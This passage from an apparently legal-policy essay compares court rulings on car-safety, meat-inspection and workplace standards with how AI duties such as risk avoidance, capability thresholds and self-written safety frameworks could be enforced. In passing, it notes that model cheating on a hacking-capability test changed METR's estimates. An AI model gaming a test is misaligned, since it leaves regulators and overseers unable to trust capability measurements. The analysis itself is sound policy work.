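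Chrysler and several other carmakers sued. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted most of the standard and held that the department could require technology that the industry had not finished developing. But the 1966 vehicle safety law required standards "in objective terms", and the judges found that the specification for the test dummy did not meet that requirement. It left too much open about the neck's flexibility, the test for chest stiffness and the head's construction. Two laboratories could each use a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different readings, so a manufacturer might pass its own test and fail the government's.

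The court said that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, and that those results must come from instruments, not opinions. It told the department to specify the dummy properly and then give manufacturers reasonable time before applying the standard.

The department fixed this defect in less than a year by publishing a detailed specification in 1973, based on a General Motors dummy. Carmakers did not have to start fitting automatic protection until the 1987 model year, but later political and legal disputes caused most of that delay.

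### Salmonella that may have arrived with the beef

Supreme Beef Processors ran a beef-grinding plant in Dallas. Under rules that USDA issued in 1996, inspectors took 53 samples in each round of tests, and a ground beef plant failed if more than five contained Salmonella. After a third failed round, USDA could withdraw its inspectors, which in practice closes a plant because it can't legally sell uninspected meat.

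The test allowed for bad luck. USDA based the limit on a national average of 7.5 per cent. By a standard calculation, a plant with that rate would fail a single round about 20 per cent of the time, but would fail three independent rounds in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. In Supreme Beef's first round, 47 per cent of the samples were positive.

The company argued that its beef was already contaminated when it arrived. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that the limit was unlawful. The meat inspection law covered meat prepared under "insanitary conditions", which the judges read to mean conditions in the plant. But the limit applied to the finished beef, so whether a plant passed could depend on its supplier's meat rather than its own cleanliness.

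After the ruling, USDA kept testing for Salmonella but could no longer close a plant just for failing the limit. Comparing samples from before and after grinding might have met the court's objection, but would have required many more tests. Customers don't care where the Salmonella came from. Congress could have protected them by directly limiting contamination in the finished meat, but the court did not think it had.

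### What a regulator has to show

These cases involve four separate requirements:

1. **Notice.** The firm can find out beforehand what it must do or avoid.
2. **A repeatable test.** The firm and the regulator can test the same thing in the same way and expect the same result, within a stated margin.
3. **Attribution.** The result reflects what this firm did or released, and not what its neighbours or suppliers did.
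4. **Statutory authority.** The legislature has allowed the regulator to impose this kind of rule.

A rule that meets one requirement can still fail in court because it misses another. Supreme Beef knew how many positive samples it was allowed, and laboratories could count them, but the company still won on attribution and authority. Adamo Wrecking won its asbestos case on authority alone, although an inspector could easily see whether the insulation was wet. Better instruments can make a test repeatable and sometimes help with attribution, but they can't give an agency authority that the legislature did not grant.

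### How courts apply "reasonable care"

Courts also enforce duties that have no repeatable test. A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence must show that the surgeon failed to take reasonable care. Usually another surgeon testifies about what a competent one would have done, and an expert explains how the mistake caused the injury. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable. They may ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether other specialists accept it.

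Regulators use open standards too. American employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973) concerned a foreman who died while riding as a passenger on a loader. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the company's citation because the government had not shown what else the company should have done to stop employees from riding on its equipment.

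The same court upheld a citation in *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), after a killer whale drowned a trainer. An expert on whale behaviour testified about the danger, and SeaWorld's special precautions for that whale helped show that the company had recognised the hazard. The government could also name ways to reduce the danger, such as barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales.

In the whale attack case, the judges compared what the employer did with particular precautions it could have taken, and nobody had to calculate the yearly chance of an attack. This approach is the best reply to the claim that a legal duty must include a number, but it works only if an expert can name a feasible precaution and explain why it would have helped.

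### Three AI duties in litigation

These cases apply to AI only by analogy, because they interpret laws about water, cars, meat and workplaces. A developer's lawyers would probably still raise the same four objections, and their chances of success would depend on the duty being enforced.

| Duty | What the regulator must prove | The developer's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unreasonable risk | A serious harm was foreseeable, and a careful developer would not have released the model in this way | Nobody can reliably estimate the risk, or someone else's actions would cause it |
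| Stay below a named capability threshold on a fixed test | The model scored above the threshold, and the testers followed the procedure | Another valid run gave a different result |
| Follow its own published framework | The framework contained a promise, and the developer broke it | The promise was too vague to break |

#### Unreasonable risk

New York considered this duty in 2025, in the ban it later dropped. Suppose the state had kept the ban and sued to stop the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A court might start with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Under that formula, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

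Suppose the four-stage attack in the earlier example would cause $1 billion of damage, and one safeguard would prevent it. The attack's chance of success could be anywhere from about one in 800,000 to one in 120, so by Hand's formula the safeguard is worth between about $1,200 and $8 million for each expected attempt. If the safeguard costs $1 million and the state expects one attempt, a developer who left it out would look negligent at the high end of that range but not at the low end. An expert would also have trouble giving the judge an error rate for the estimate, because there have been so few attacks to check it against.

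Legal responsibility for a machine also depends on whether someone could foresee the failure and took precautions against it, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped fund. They say a developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the opposite may be true of a business using the model. If an attacker combined answers from three companies' models, the state would have to divide responsibility among the companies, much as an official would have to divide responsibility for a polluted river among its polluters.

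The state would have a stronger case if it identified a particular safeguard that the developer left out. If four competitors blocked a class of dangerous requests and the developer did not, an expert could explain what the safeguard does and why a careful developer would use it. The dispute would then be much more like the killer whale case. But if every developer left out the same safeguard, the state would have to persuade the court that the whole industry was careless.

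#### A named threshold with a fixed test

The state could avoid arguing about total risk if a law prohibited the unrestricted release of any model that completes the 32-step attack on a simulated network at least once in ten attempts. Such a law would give developers clear notice, and the test would measure a property of the model itself, much as a sample from a pipe measures one plant's waste.

The weak point would be repeatability. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the developer and the regulator each run the test once, they would get opposite results about 48 per cent of the time, even if both followed the procedure exactly. The law would have to specify whose run counts, or require enough attempts to make disagreement rare. It would also have to fix the software, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimates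 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The *Chrysler* court required a test to give identical results every time, and no test of a system whose answers vary could do that. But the court was interpreting a car safety law. An AI law could define compliance statistically, as the Salmonella rule did by allowing up to five positive samples in 53.

Attribution would be harder if one company adapted another's model. A small firm that fine-tunes a model it downloaded may inherit a hacking ability, just as Supreme Beef may have received its bacteria with the meat. The origin doesn't matter if the law prohibits releasing any model with that ability, but if the law punishes careless development, the test score does not show that this firm was careless. The legislature would also have to set the threshold or clearly authorise an agency to do so. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require developers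 to set their own.

#### The developer's own framework

A developer's duty to follow its own framework is the easiest to prove, because the state needs only the version in force at the time and evidence of what the developer did. If a developer promised to get two outside reviews before every release and got only one, emails, contracts and witnesses could establish the breach, and no expert would have to estimate the danger. The developer would also have difficulty arguing that it lacked notice of the requirement, since it wrote the promise.

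Legal authority should not be a problem either. California's law expressly requires large developers to follow their frameworks, whereas the majority in *San Francisco* found nothing in the Clean Water Act that authorised the disputed terms. The requirement applies even though a framework is, in Alito's terms, a restriction from within, which the developer writes and imposes on itself.

The weakness of this duty is that an AI developer can satisfy it by obeying terms it chose for itself, whereas the permit shield protects a city that obeys terms EPA has approved. If the developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the attorney general will need experts to testify about what a careful developer would have done, as she would under a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.
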